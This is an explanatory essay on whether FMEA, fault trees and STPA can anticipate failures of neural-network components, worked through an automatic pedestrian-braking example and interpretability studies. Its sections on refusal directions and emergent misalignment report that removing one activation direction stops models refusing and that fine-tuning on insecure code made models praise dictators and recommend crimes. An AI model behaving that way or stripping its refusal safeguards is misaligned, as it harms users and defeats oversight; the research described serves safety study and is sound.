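# Can FMEA, fault trees and STPA find the failures of learned systems?

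## What hazard analysis does, and what a learned component changes

Hazard analysis means trying to list, before a system goes into use, the ways it could cause harm. Engineers can then change the design, add protection, or limit where and how the system operates. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the parts or process steps one by one and traces the effect of each failure. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of events that would cause it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that would be unsafe in a given context. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces FMEA to a weapons procedure of 1949 and fault trees to work at Bell Laboratories in 1961 on the Minuteman missile. Systems then consisted largely of electromechanical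 parts, which wear out, jam and break.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers called weights that together turn an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a list of pedestrians. A network can behave dangerously even when nothing in it is worn or broken, and there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. Whether FMEA, fault trees or STPA can list its failures in advance depends a good deal on what counts as a failure and what counts as listing one.

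### Hazard, failure and reliability

In their handbook for STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as death or injury. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard. The wind and the distance to the nearest town determine whether the release harms anyone, but the designers control neither, so analysts treat both as outside the system. A hazard is also a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard narrows the search to one part from the start.

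A component is whatever the analysts treat as one unit, such as a valve, a program or a flight crew. It fails when it does not do what somebody specified it to do. A failure mode is a way of failing, such as a valve sticking open or sticking closed. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification for a given time under given conditions. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* that there can be no failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirement, since any behaviour is then acceptable. Brakes that work as specified have not failed if the driver presses the pedal too late and hits the car in front.

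Safety is a different property from reliability. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. The standard engineering example is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its landing legs and software both met their requirements. The legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software engineers understood such signals to mean touchdown, so their program shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

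*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) adds the example of a chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which exploded in 2014. The protective devices all worked as designed. An automatic protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the plant's exhaust gas system, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

The engineers who wrote the requirements can fairly be said to have failed in these cases, but recognizing that does not put the missing entry on the analyst's list. An analyst going through the lander's parts could have written "leg sensor signals touchdown too early" and followed that line to the crash. Nothing in the sensor's specification would have prompted the entry, because the early signal complied with it. Thomas draws scenarios that begin with a failure and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping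 circles, since a failure can be harmless and a scenario can be unsafe without any failure.

### An emergency brake for pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking is now ordinary equipment. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a pledge to fit it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds they sell in the United States, and that current systems can typically detect pedestrians. They are far from perfect at it. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for a stricter standard from 2029 to 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the extension to tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

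Manufacturers seldom publish their designs, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. The example here is a simplified brake based on that design, with five parts.

| Part | What it does | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Tracks objects ahead and supplies the time left before a collision | Engineers' specification |
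| Camera | Sends ten images a second to the detector | Engineers' specification |
| Detector (a neural network) | Reports whether an image shows a pedestrian, and where | Training on example images |
| Braking rule | Commands full braking when the radar puts a collision less than four seconds away and the detector reports a pedestrian in the same place | A programmer |
| Driver | Watches the road and can brake at any moment | Human judgement and habit |

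The hazard is that the car does not brake for a person in its path. Since the driver is one of the five parts, the hazard arises only when neither the rule nor the driver brakes in time. SMIRK's developers also considered the opposite hazard, "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can do almost nothing when the car brakes by itself. A detector that reports a pedestrian on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but cause more ghost braking.

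Suppose the detector misses a person 30 metres ahead in one image. Whether this counts as a failure depends on which of SMIRK's requirements is applied. One says the detector must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when a collision is less than four seconds away, so the miss is a failure. Another, which turns the first into something testers can measure, allows the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so a single miss is within specification. Only the second kind of requirement is realistic for a trained detector, but it limits the average miss rate, so no individual wrong answer violates it.

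"Failure mode" is hard to define for a learned component, so it is better to look for a hazardous output, which is a dangerous thing the component can do, described at its interface, whether or not the specification tolerates it. The description has to account for duration. At 50 km/h the car travels about 1.4 metres per image, so one missed image hardly matters if the next is right. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) note in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that in driving systems generally, a momentary miss may do no harm but a persistent one may become impossible to make up for. For the same reason, one of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of runs of five images, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one. The hazardous output in the example is therefore that the detector reports no pedestrian for so long that full braking can no longer stop the car short of the person.

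### Two meanings of "emergent"

Engineers often describe dangerous behaviour without a broken part as emergent. The word covers two quite different situations.

One is the interaction failure, in which each part does what it was specified to do but the parts together cause harm. Leveson and Thomas use "emergent" for properties that appear only when components interact. The Mars lander failed this way, and the brake could too. SMIRK's detector has to place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Suppose the programmer of the braking rule, to avoid braking for false detections, made it ignore any pedestrian detected more than 30 centimetres from the radar's object. If the radar has the position exactly right and the detector is 45 centimetres out, which its specification permits, the rule discards the detection as it was written to, and the car does not brake. An engineer could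 find this problem just by comparing the two specifications.

The other is the distributed fault, in which a neural network's wrong behaviour comes from many weights jointly and cannot be assigned to any one of them. The next section covers the evidence that network faults are like this. Suppose the detector misses a person who is crouching to tie a shoelace. Each weight has the value that training gave it. Nobody specified what any single weight should do, so by the book's reasoning about requirements, no single weight can fail. There are no two specifications to compare, because the fault lies inside one of the five parts, among many weights that have no separate functions.

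Because of this difference, STPA belongs in a comparison with FMEA and fault trees, even though Leveson developed it to cover more than component failure. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Its users draw a diagram in which boxes represent controllers and the things they control, and arrows represent commands and feedback. The diagram suits interaction failures well because they happen along the arrows, whereas a distributed fault happens inside a box.

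STPA users can divide a component into smaller parts when they know what each part is responsible for. Leveson and Thomas, for example, divide an aircraft's brake control unit into a controller for automatic braking and a controller for the hydraulics, each with its own responsibilities. A trained detector has no such list of internal responsibilities, and in practice people analyze it as a single unit. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA or the accident model behind it to systems with learned components, and in all of them the smallest unit was an entire component. Their own extension divides a network into its layers but still treats each layer as a single unit.

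STPA is still useful for analysing the detector. Each controller in an STPA diagram has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls, and a wrong process model is a standard cause of unsafe commands. Leveson's column includes the example of a driver, human or computer, who brakes too late because they don't see a pedestrian. An analyst using STPA can therefore record, without knowing anything about the detector's weights, that the braking rule may be relying on a process model that omits a pedestrian who is on the road. It is less clear how much more the analyst can find.

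### Three levels of catching a failure

Much of the disagreement over whether a method "finds" the failures of learned systems comes from running together three separate achievements.

**Naming the hazardous output.** The analyst writes that the detector may report no pedestrian when one is in the car's path. Writing this requires knowing only the detector's interface, and the output can be wrong in only a few ways: the detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, put one in the wrong place, or report too late. The entry can already justify adding a second sensor or a braking rule that does not depend on the detector alone.

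Naming the **triggering condition** means identifying the input or situation in which the hazardous output occurs. Reflective clothing at night is a likely example. IIHS tested three 2023 cars with differently dressed pedestrian targets, and Automotive Dive reports that reflective strips, which help human drivers see people in the dark, hindered the emergency brakes of some of the cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* describes night tests by the motoring association AAA in which the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. An analyst reasoning from human eyesight would probably have expected such clothing to help.

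Once engineers know a condition, they can test for it, collect training images of it, or restrict the system's use. But the list of conditions has no natural end. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's account, the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance, and these factors combine.

**Naming the internal cause** means finding what in the weights, the training or the data makes the condition produce the output. For the reflective strips, the cause might be that the training images contained hardly anyone wearing them. The track tests cannot settle this because they tested whole cars, and a car's failure to stop does not show which part went wrong. Qi and colleagues argue that such causes can lie in the network's architecture, its training or the collection of its data, and that watching the system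 in operation will not fully uncover them. Finding a cause makes it possible to repair the system, and perhaps to predict other conditions that would trigger the same output.

Car makers already have a scheme close to this in ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. In its model, a triggering condition activates a "functional insufficiency", which produces a hazardous output that contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. One reason not to adopt the standard's terms as they stand is that their definitions are circular. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the definition of hazardous behaviour depends on triggering conditions and insufficiencies, whose own definitions depend on hazardous behaviour. Describing the output at the component's interface first avoids this circularity.

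The other reason is that an insufficiency may not identify an internal cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of an object detector whose detection rate is too low, which restates that the detector misses objects without explaining why. The standard is realistic about triggering conditions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the standard's procedure as shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, so users do not have to claim that they have listed every triggering condition.

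A team can reach these levels in any order. The clothing tests revealed a triggering condition but no internal cause. A developer who notices that the training set contains no wheelchair users has a likely internal cause before anyone has seen the detector miss one. If an FMEA table written before the car went on sale includes "pedestrian not detected", it has identified the reflective-strip failure at the output level, even if nobody on the team thought about clothing.

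## Why a neural network can fail without a faulty part

An engineer who takes apart a failed valve may find a worn seal. A neural network that detects pedestrians is easier to inspect, but even a complete inspection doesn't lead directly to an internal cause of a failure. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know every number in a network exactly, can change any of them and can read every intermediate result, but almost none of these numbers has an obvious meaning.

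Most of the evidence on where network faults lie comes from language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text. They are usually far larger than a pedestrian detector but do the same kind of arithmetic.

### How a network stores what it has learned

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons that work on the same inputs form a layer. Their outputs, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. During training, a program measures the error in the network's answers to some examples, changes all the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times.

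Researchers have had more success interpreting directions than neurons. A layer's activations are a list of perhaps 5,000 numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among them. A feature is something the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. Many features seem to correspond to directions, so the more strongly the pattern appears in the activations, the more strongly the feature is present.

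A network can hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose part of a detector has to hold three features, "upright figure", "wheel" and "foliage", in two numbers. It can represent each feature as a direction in a plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. If an image contains only an upright figure, the reading for that feature is 1 and the readings for the other two are −0.5, which the next layer can treat as zero. But if a figure and a wheel appear together, they partly cancel, and both readings drop to 0.5. If a later layer reports a pedestrian only when the reading for "upright figure" is at least 0.6, the detector will find a person standing alone but miss a person holding a bicycle. It misses that person even though both numbers are correct, and the failure can't be traced to one number per feature because neither number represents a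 single feature.

That example is invented, but small trained networks do behave this way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how these networks pack in more features as the features become rarer, because rare features seldom occur together and interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) argues that large language models probably do the same, since they store information about people of very modest prominence, and there are presumably more such people than the models have neurons. If detectors also pack features this way, their errors will tend to occur on unusual combinations of ordinary things, which are also the triggering conditions an analyst is least likely to think of.

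### What could count as a part

Hazard analysis needs units with a specification to violate, and a network offers at least six candidates.

| Candidate | What it is | Specification it could violate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One stored number | Only that the copy in memory matches the released file |
| Neuron | A weighted sum of inputs, passed through a simple function | None, and in superposition it takes part in many features |
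| Layer | A block of neurons working on the same inputs | The format of its inputs and outputs, but no task |
| Feature | A direction in the activations | A description that researchers write after finding it |
| Circuit | Several neurons or features that carry out a step together | A function that researchers infer after finding it |
| Whole model | Everything from input to output | Requirements such as SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians |

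The entry for weights is useful because a memory error can change a weight. A part has then failed in the ordinary sense, and an analyst can list that failure in advance. The difficulty is with networks that fail while running exactly as their developers saved them.

Features and circuits are the closest things a neural network has to parts with functions, but researchers can describe only what they respond to, because nobody has specified what they should respond to. Suppose researchers find a feature they call "wheel", and it responds only weakly to the wheels of a wheelchair. Either the feature has failed or the name is too broad, and there is no specification to settle which. Developers write requirements in advance only for the whole model, and an analyst who treats the whole model as the part is again limited to describing its outputs.

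### Removing parts to see what they do

An analyst filling in an FMEA table asks what would happen if a given part failed. Researchers ask nearly the same question when they ablate part of a network, which means switching it off or replacing its output with something irrelevant, then measuring what changes.

McGrath and colleagues experimented on a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. The model is a transformer, in which each layer adds its contribution to a running list of numbers that all later layers can read. An attention part brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP works on one word at a time. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with what the same layer produced for other prompts, and tracked the score of the word the model had originally favoured.

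They compared the layer's direct contribution to that score with how far the score fell after the replacement, once the later layers had reacted. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the contribution. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer also removes input that later layers may need. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some of the late MLPs, which normally lower the favoured word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 they explained 92% of the variance in how the network changed.

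Earlier researchers had attributed such self-repair to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards backups. But this model was trained without dropout, and it is still unclear why self-repair arises. McGrath and colleagues worked with factual prompts and whole layers of one model, so the 70% figure may not hold elsewhere. They mention older work on image classifiers with a similar layered design, whose layers often did not depend on one another, so a camera-based detector may well have some of the same resilience.

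Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, that layers counteract each other even when nothing has been removed. They compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 words and word fragments, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for contributions that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so each layer was partly undoing the one before. When the researchers strengthened a layer's contribution, the next layer corrected it more strongly. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared gradually. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show it. Where it does occur, a feature found in one layer's output may be largely gone a layer later, so a list of features compiled from that layer would include some that hardly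 affect the answer.

Self-repair makes the effect of a part's failure a poor guide to what the part does. If a layer adds 10 points to the right answer's score and later layers restore 7 when it is removed, the score falls by only 3 in a removal test. An analyst who ranked layers by such tests would put those with strong backups near the bottom, and McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are also more likely to have backups. They also ask whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produces it in the intact network or with the layers that would compensate if that one were removed.

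Engineers routinely handle ordinary backups, which they know about because they installed them and which do the same thing every time. In a network, researchers discover the compensation by removing something, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same parts compensate from one prompt to the next. A more basic objection is that ablation imitates a part that stops working, and no part has stopped working when the detector misses the person crouching to tie a shoelace.

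### How many combinations there are

If one part can cover for another, testing parts one at a time will miss some failures. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a clear case in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They identified four neurons, silenced them in every combination, and measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact model's perplexity was 17.9. Silencing any one neuron raised it to at most 18.5, any two to at most 19.7, and any three to at most 24.9. Silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million, and the model could no longer produce language. Testing these neurons singly, in pairs and in threes would not have revealed this collapse.

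No one can test every combination of weights or neurons. A network with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of weights. Testing them at a million pairs a second would take about 16,000 years. Qin and colleagues count about 62 million neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, which can form roughly 6 × 10²⁹ sets of four.

There are too many combinations of neurons to list them all, but it is still possible to find a dangerous one. Qin and colleagues added noise to a text, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until the model collapsed. This takes at most about as many tests as there are neurons, and it worked in all 21 models they tried, with sets of between 3 and 45 neurons. They could search this way because perplexity measures total collapse, but there is no such measure for a failure nobody has thought of.

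### Single weights that a model cannot do without

In one respect, a network's behaviour does depend on a few crucial weights, which weakens the case for distributed faults. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its output became gibberish. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, the average fell by only one point.

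The mechanism is partly understood. The super weight multiplies an activation that is already large, and the resulting spike persists through all later layers. Removing the weight shifts probability from meaningful words to words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the weight, the most likely word was "the", at 9%. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined.

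Follow-up studies confirmed the effect but suggest it is less universal. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Five other models had no published locations, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the part of each network where super weights usually occur, and nothing happened. This shows that size is a bad way to find super weights, but leaves open whether those five models have any. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks and use only a few for each word. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when its candidate super weights were zeroed.

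Fragility also varies widely between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that silencing five neurons was enough to disable LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that works with images and text, while disabling InstructBLIP, a comparable model, required silencing at least 1,200.

Super weights suit hazard analysis because they are small, locatable parts whose loss has a known and severe effect. An analyst can write "memory error in a super weight" in a table and ask for extra protection of that memory. When a super weight is lost, the model writes gibberish, which is hard to overlook and does not mislead anyone.

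Smaller amounts of damage can be harder to notice because the model may still write fluently. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) removed up to two weights per million, choosing those that were both large and influential. The models often broke down entirely, but one wrote a fluent solution to a problem about sharing $20 that divided the money among three siblings instead of four. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing whole layers can similarly cause a sharp drop in mathematics and coding performance while the text stays fluent.

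However, these experiments locate what a model needs to work, but they don't show why a working model goes wrong. Right and wrong answers all depend on a super weight, so it cannot explain why the detector misses the crouching person and finds the one standing beside them.

### Single directions that govern a behaviour

Research on refusal comes closer to explaining behaviour. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a single direction in the activations largely controlled this behaviour. Removing the direction stopped models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests.

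According to *Minionese* (2026), one group showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal, and another found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests the model lacks the ability to fulfill. It finds a distinct direction for each kind, with a shared core.

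Emergent misalignment is the more important case here because it is a fault that nobody intended. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned (further trained) a chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

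Other groups have reproduced the effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists reproductions in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, with training data such as bad medical and risky financial advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model from zero to about 41%. The comparison with the security course has replicated less well. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the course version produced slightly more misalignment than the plain insecure code.

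Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a list of 2.1 million. They compared the model's activations on 44 prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour, before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most. Then they added each direction to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave, and narrowed the list to ten.

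The most powerful of the ten features normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in books and articles, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of speaker in its original training, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened its imitation of the bad ones because that was an easy way to make bad advice more likely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single one could make up to 62% of answers misaligned, and the web documents that activated these features were full of villains and domination.

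A few nameable features largely accounted for a broad and dangerous change in behaviour, which is strong evidence that network faults are not always diffuse.

### Concentrated in activations, spread over weights

A direction is a pattern across thousands of activations, and many weights help to produce it. Nadaf's experiments show how much such directions can affect a model's behaviour. Nadaf first extracted a small group of persona directions from the Qwen model before fine-tuning, by having it process the same replies once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Blocking the persona directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. The model trained with the persona directions blocked also failed to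 learn the bad advice itself, so the procedure may have removed its general ability to portray a bad character.

Nadaf then tried to target the same directions through the weights, without success. When the weights were prevented from changing along those directions during fine-tuning, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Three different edits to the weights after fine-tuning also failed to remove the problem. One subtracted the persona component from the total change in the weights, but that component made up only 0.3% of the change. All three edits used the same method to translate the directions into weights, so a better method might succeed. Blocking the directions in the activations of an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment.

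A failure can come from a single small add-on to a network and still not be traceable to any one weight. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, the smallest standard kind of add-on to a model's weights. For a block of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, such an adapter consists of just 10,000 numbers, but adding it changes all 25 million weights in the block.

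Ordinary fine-tuning appears to work the same way. Subramanian and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice science questions, found the 1,000 places where its weights had changed most, and repeated the training with those places frozen. Accuracy was 62.8% with the freeze and 62.7% without it.

Faults like emergent misalignment are therefore spread across many weights, but fairly concentrated for an analyst who can work with directions. Other faults may not be so concentrated. Refusal and villainous speech are broad patterns that appear throughout much of the training data, which is probably why networks represent them compactly. None of these studies traced a narrow error, such as missing a person in an unusual posture, to a direction.

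### Could an analyst have listed the part beforehand?

An analyst can still find super weights before release by examining the trained network. Yu and colleagues located them by running the model on one short prompt, and found them in the same places after further training for chat. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same stability for a few subnetworks that are essential to mixture-of-experts models.

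For persona features the answer is less clear, although the features certainly existed in advance. Nadaf saved the persona directions to disk before any of the fine-tuning runs whose effects they were meant to prevent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) partly predicted, from a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning, how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. But all of this work came after Betley and colleagues' discovery. Nadaf compared reckless with cautious speakers because researchers already knew that training on bad advice in one field could make a model behave badly in others. Before 2025, an analyst reviewing a plan to train on insecure code would have had little reason to make that comparison.

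Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search had the same advantage, because they knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it. They also tried the first step of the search without those prompts, using only activations on the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. A reviewer who read through those 100 and found a feature for villains' speech in a model trained on car-repair advice would surely have asked questions. The toxic persona feature can also give an early warning, since it rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could work out what a suspicious feature does without knowing the misbehaviour, and they leave the discovery of unforeseen problems to future research.

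So a list of GPT-4o's features could have included the toxic persona before anyone saw the model misbehave, and developers may yet find such lists useful as inventories of parts. But the persona would have been one of 2.1 million entries, with no specification to violate and no known effect until somebody tried the fine-tuning.

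## Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)

An FMEA begins with an inventory of parts or process steps. This inventory is difficult to make for a neural network because nobody specifies what its neurons or features should do. People who apply FMEA to learned systems have therefore had to inventory something else, such as the network's outputs or the steps of its development, and that choice largely determines which failures they can list.

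Perreault and Gallegos (2026), in *Analysis of Systemic Failures in Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, find that modern textbooks still describe much the same procedure as the 1949 military original. Gaens (2026), in *ASQ RRD series webinar*, notes that aerospace and defence engineers kept using a later standard, MIL-STD-1629A, after the US Department of Defense cancelled it in 1998. The intended replacement for that standard, SAE International's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), appeared in January 2026 and applies to software and processes as well as physical products.

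### Filling in the table

The team chooses a system and writes down what each part should do. For every part, it lists the failure modes, the effect of each one on the user or the rest of the system, the possible causes, and the existing checks that might catch the problem. The team then gives each row of this table three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection measures how likely the current checks are to miss the problem, from 1 if they will almost certainly catch it to 10 if they will almost certainly miss it.

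The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number, or RPN, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. It then sorts the rows by RPN, changes the design to address the worst ones, and scores those rows again. In principle, the team repeats this until every row falls below a threshold set in advance.

Here are four rows for the emergency brake, with scores invented for illustration.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Current check | Severity × occurrence × detection | RPN |
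|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Loses track of the object ahead | No automatic braking | Ice on the sensor cover | Self-test and warning light | 10 × 3 × 2 | 60 |
| Camera | Sends the same image over and over | No braking for someone who has just stepped out | Electronic fault | Counter on each image | 10 × 2 × 2 | 40 |
| Detector | Reports no pedestrian for so long that full braking can no longer stop the car short of the person | No braking in time | Person looks unlike those in the training images | Tests on stored images | 10 × 4 × 7 | 280 |
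| Detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Ghost braking, and perhaps a collision from behind | Object shaped like a person | Tests on stored images | 7 × 4 × 5 | 140 |

FMEA suits the first two rows well. Ice and electronic faults are familiar causes, repair records give some idea of how often they occur, and a self-test can catch them while the car is moving. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) uses FMEA to list the possible failures of vehicle cameras and their effects.

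The third row has the highest score, so the team would deal with it first, perhaps by letting the radar command gentler braking without the detector's agreement, or by warning the driver earlier. The team can write this row before anyone trains the network, when such changes are still easy to make.

### What the row for a missed pedestrian leaves out

The row does not identify which people the detector will miss. The cause it lists, "looks unlike those in the training images", would fit almost any miss, so it gives engineers nothing to test or repair.

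Real FMEA tables have this problem too. Perreault and Gallegos reproduce several rows from an unnamed manufacturer of medical devices. One row concerns an algorithm with AI elements that draws borders around objects in live video. The failure mode is "incorrect border identification", and the listed cause restates it by saying that the algorithm cannot accurately identify boundaries in the image. The team scored the row 10 × 3 × 3 = 90. The project later fell behind schedule because nobody could predict when training would make the algorithm good enough.

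The occurrence score is also hard to justify. Suppose the detector misses one in 100 people who are standing and one in two who are crouching, and that one pedestrian in 50 is crouching. It then misses about 2% of pedestrians overall, which is within SMIRK's limit of 7%, but about half of the people it misses are crouching. A single occurrence score for "misses pedestrian" doesn't show this difference. The team could fix that by giving crouching people their own row, but somebody would have to think of crouching first, and FMEA has no step that would bring it to mind.

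Perreault and Gallegos propose a stricter rule, that every failure mode must violate a stated requirement. They consider any that does not to be either invalid or badly defined. The rule would have removed another of the manufacturer's rows, in which a temperature monitor shut down an overheating system as intended. The team had recorded the shutdown as a failure and given it an RPN of 200, more than twice the score of the border algorithm. But the rule would also make it harder to list dangerous behaviour that the requirements permit, such as the early signals from the Mars lander's leg sensors.

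### One failure at a time

Each row of an FMEA normally assumes that everything else works. If low sun blinds the camera, the analyst can reasonably write in the effect column that the driver will brake. If the driver fails to see someone, the analyst can write that the automatic system will brake. Both rows look tolerable, but low sun can blind the camera and the driver at the same time.

An analyst could add rows for pairs of failures, but a table with 200 rows has 19,900 pairs. Even adding them all would not cover an interaction failure, such as the braking rule that discards a pedestrian detected 45 centimetres out of place. A careful team might notice that mismatch while tracing the effect of position errors, but would be less likely to if it began with a list of ways to violate the specification.

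### Multiplying the scores

The three scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, as multiplying the scores assumes. For example, a failure with a severity of 10 might have an RPN of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and one with a severity of 5 might have an RPN of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75. The second gets attention first. If the team's scale had labelled the second failure's injuries 3 instead of 5, they would still rank below the first failure's, but the RPN would drop to 45 and the first failure would take priority.

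Very different failures can also have the same RPN. There are 24 ways to reach an RPN of 60. One is 10 × 6 × 1, a deadly and fairly frequent failure that the checks should catch, and another is 1 × 6 × 10, a nuisance that nobody can detect.

Another row from the medical device manufacturer shows how much can depend on one score. The team was planning a feature to steady moving images, and foresaw that the processor might not keep up and the system would crash. It scored severity 8 and occurrence 5, but gave detection the best possible score of 1 because it planned to test what it took to be extreme cases. The resulting RPN of 40 made the risk acceptable. The tests proved ineffective, and the manufacturer had to correct the problem in a later release. With a detection score of 9, the RPN would have been 360.

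Researchers have proposed many other scoring schemes, and the car industry's 2019 handbook supplements the RPN with rules for breaking ties. Such schemes can address problems with the arithmetic, but they cannot make up for a team's misplaced confidence in a test. Testing a detector on stored images can reveal only the kinds of miss that those images contain.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. Its computers ran ordinary programmed software, so the accident is a useful test of what FMEA can find when analysts can read every line of the design. This account comes from *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

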